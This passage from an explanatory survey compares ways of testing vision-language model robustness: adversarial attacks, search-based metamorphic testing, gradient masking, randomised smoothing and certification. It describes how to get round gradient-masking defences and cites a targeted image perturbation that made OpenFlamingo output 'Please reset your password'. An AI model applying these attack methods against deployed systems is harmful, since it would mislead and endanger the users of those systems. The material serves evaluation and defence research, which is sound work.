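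The guided search also made it harder to preserve the questions' meaning. Yu and Rieser asked people about 198 of the altered questions. By majority vote, the original answer was still correct for 86.4%, no longer correct for 8.1%, and uncertain for the rest. About a third of the alterations swapped British and American spellings, such as "color" and "colour", but others replaced "fireplace" with "furnace". When Yu and Rieser loosened the limit on changes in meaning, successful attacks rose from 135 to 219 out of 2,064, but the replacements then included "untitled" for "titled". Any search for variants that change a model's answer tends to favour those whose correct answer has also changed, so its results need more checking than a random sample.

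*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* searches over ordinary image changes instead of pixel patterns. The search combines up to six changes, including rotation by up to 5°, zooming by up to 30% and a shift of up to 3%. Like Weissl and colleagues' search, it repeatedly keeps and varies the combinations that alter the image least and the model's output most. The models had to list the objects in 30 underwater photographs, a task closely related to VQA.

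When the program applied one change, 92.8% of the variants from the search altered BLIP's output, compared with 37.8% of random variants. The search keeps returning to changes that work, so the 92.8% doesn't estimate how often users would see failures. The random figure is a closer estimate, but only if users' photographs vary as widely and evenly as the random settings do. Both figures may also include correct answers, because any change in an object count was a violation, even though zooming in could push an object out of the frame.

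The search didn't always outperform random sampling. On a measure that combines how small a change is with how large its effect is, the search did better for BLIP on 11 of the 30 images and worse on seven, with no clear difference on the other 12. For CLIP, whose confidence scores can guide the search in finer steps, it did better on 16 images and worse on one.

### Why a failed attack is not a guarantee

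An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Schlarmann and Hein ran targeted attacks on 100 images, trying to make OpenFlamingo produce an exact caption within a bound of 1/255:

| Steps | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 500 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 83% |

A tester who stopped after ten steps would have found no successful attacks on a model that was very easy to fool. Schlarmann and Hein could run only 500 steps in their main VQA tests, and they expect more steps would have done more damage.

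A defence can also make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model, which is called gradient masking. Suppose the software rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the model receives the image. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. But a change that pushes values over a rounding threshold still reaches the model and can fool it. An attacker could find such a change by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or by transferring an image from a similar model. If a transfer attack succeeds where a white-box attack with the same bound fails, the defence may be masking the gradient, because the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.

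Randomness can have a similar effect. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to each image just before an ordinary VLM processed it, and accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to about the level of the adversarially trained models. The attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, although the attacker used the target's gradients. The result suggests that the damaging patterns are delicate. The defence is useful against attackers who are unaware of it, but the result doesn't show how well it would work against attackers who know about it.

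*PDA* (2026) proposes a defence that randomly rewords questions and breaks them into parts. It tests the defence against ordinary PGD, transfer attacks and attacks that only query the model, as well as harder attacks that optimise the image over many random draws of the defence. The harder attacks matter because, as Xu and colleagues noted in 2017, later attacks had broken almost all of the defences proposed for image classifiers.

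Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could lower it further. A lower bound requires certification, a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. In the linear example, no permitted change can lower the score by more than $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so a correct answer that leads by more than that will stay ahead.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. An attack fools it on 60, and a certification method proves that 15 of the others are safe. Worst-case accuracy on these questions is then between 15% and 40%, because neither method shows whether the remaining 25 are safe.

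Proofs of this kind are hard for deep networks. A program can calculate how far each layer's output could move and pass that range to the next layer, but the ranges widen with each layer, and for a large VLM they usually become too wide to prove anything.

Randomised smoothing avoids this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and taking the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer's share is at least $p$, the majority answer can't change as long as

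$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p=0.99$, the limit is 0.58. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one level gives $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=388/255=1.52$, so even this strong majority doesn't cover a bound of 1/255. The proof also applies to the majority answer over noisy copies, which may be less accurate than the model's ordinary answer.

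Certification is easy when the set of changes is small. For example, there are only 32 ways to shift an image left or right by 1 to 16 whole pixels. If a model always gives the same answer to identical inputs, a tester can try all 32 shifts and know for certain how it responds to each on that image, without access to the model's weights.

### Why neither test contains the other

A model that survives an attack may still fail under milder, realistic changes, because a change that looks mild to a person can be large when measured pixel by pixel. If a picture contains a sharp edge between black and white, a two-pixel shift changes the values next to the edge by 255 levels. An attack with a bound of 8/255 doesn't cover the shifted image, and neither does a certificate for the same bound, so even a model with a perfect certificate could give a different answer after the shift.

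The same is true of weak noise. The lightest Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench* has a standard deviation of about five levels, so it would change about 12% of the colour values by more than eight levels. An attack on the image can't cover reworded questions either, because rewording changes no pixels.

In the other direction, a model that passes every shift, crop and blur may still fail on a pixel pattern that an attacker has computed, since ordinary photography is very unlikely to produce one. Here is how the main methods compare:

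| Method | Access needed | Cost per question | Realism | Is the correct answer preserved? | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling realistic changes | Answers | One query per variant | High, if the sample matches real use | Usually, but needs checking | An estimated failure rate for those changes |
| Searching realistic changes or wordings | Answers, sometimes scores | From a few queries to thousands | Single changes are ordinary, but combinations may be rare | Less often, because the search favours faulty variants | Such failures exist |
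| Transfer attack | Weights of a similar model | One attack, then one query to the target | Only with an attacker | Yes, if the bound is small | The target fails on this image |
| White-box attack | The target's weights | Often hundreds of gradient calculations | Only with an attacker | Yes, if the bound is small | An upper bound on worst-case accuracy |
| Certification | Usually the target's weights | Usually too high for a large VLM | Covers every change within the bound | Yes, if the bound is small | A lower bound on worst-case accuracy |

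White-box attacks can more easily keep the correct answer unchanged. If no colour value changes by more than one level, the altered picture looks the same as the original, so the original answer still applies without a human check. A black-box tester who crops the picture or rewords the question can't assume that the original answer still applies.

How realistic an attack is depends on whether anyone has a reason to carry it out. Schlarmann and Hein consider a third party who publishes altered images for other people's models to process. With a perturbation bound of 1/255, they made OpenFlamingo output "Please reset your password" for about half of the images, and with 4/255 for all of them. Such attacks are a serious concern for a system that reads pictures from the web, but much less so for someone photographing their own kitchen, where blur and poor framing are more likely problems.

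### Both kinds of test on the same model

The results of *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* allow a rough comparison on the same two models. Without visual CoT, the average relative drop in accuracy is about 11% for the eight corruptions alone and 18.6% when the four white-box attacks are included. With visual CoT, it is about 17% and 26.3%. This suggests that the attacks did perhaps two to three times as much damage as the corruptions.

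Ishmam and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on VQA v2 with corruptions, and Cui and colleagues tested it on the same dataset with attacks on the encoder, so the results can be compared. The model's clean accuracy was similar in both studies.

| Change to the image | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Strongest JPEG compression | 5.6 |
| Mildest shot noise | 8.9 |
| Encoder attack, bound of 8/255 | 14.1 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 17.4 |
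| Strongest shot noise | 33.9 |
| Encoder attack, bound of 51/255 | 33.8 |

The nearly invisible attack reduced accuracy more than heavy compression did, but less than heavy, clearly visible noise. Attacking the whole model instead of only its encoder would probably have reduced accuracy much further, so the table understates what a white-box attacker could achieve. The table does show that a model can lose as much accuracy from an ordinary bad photograph as from an attack on its encoder. These comparisons cover too few models to establish whether the models most robust to bad photographs are also the most robust to attacks.
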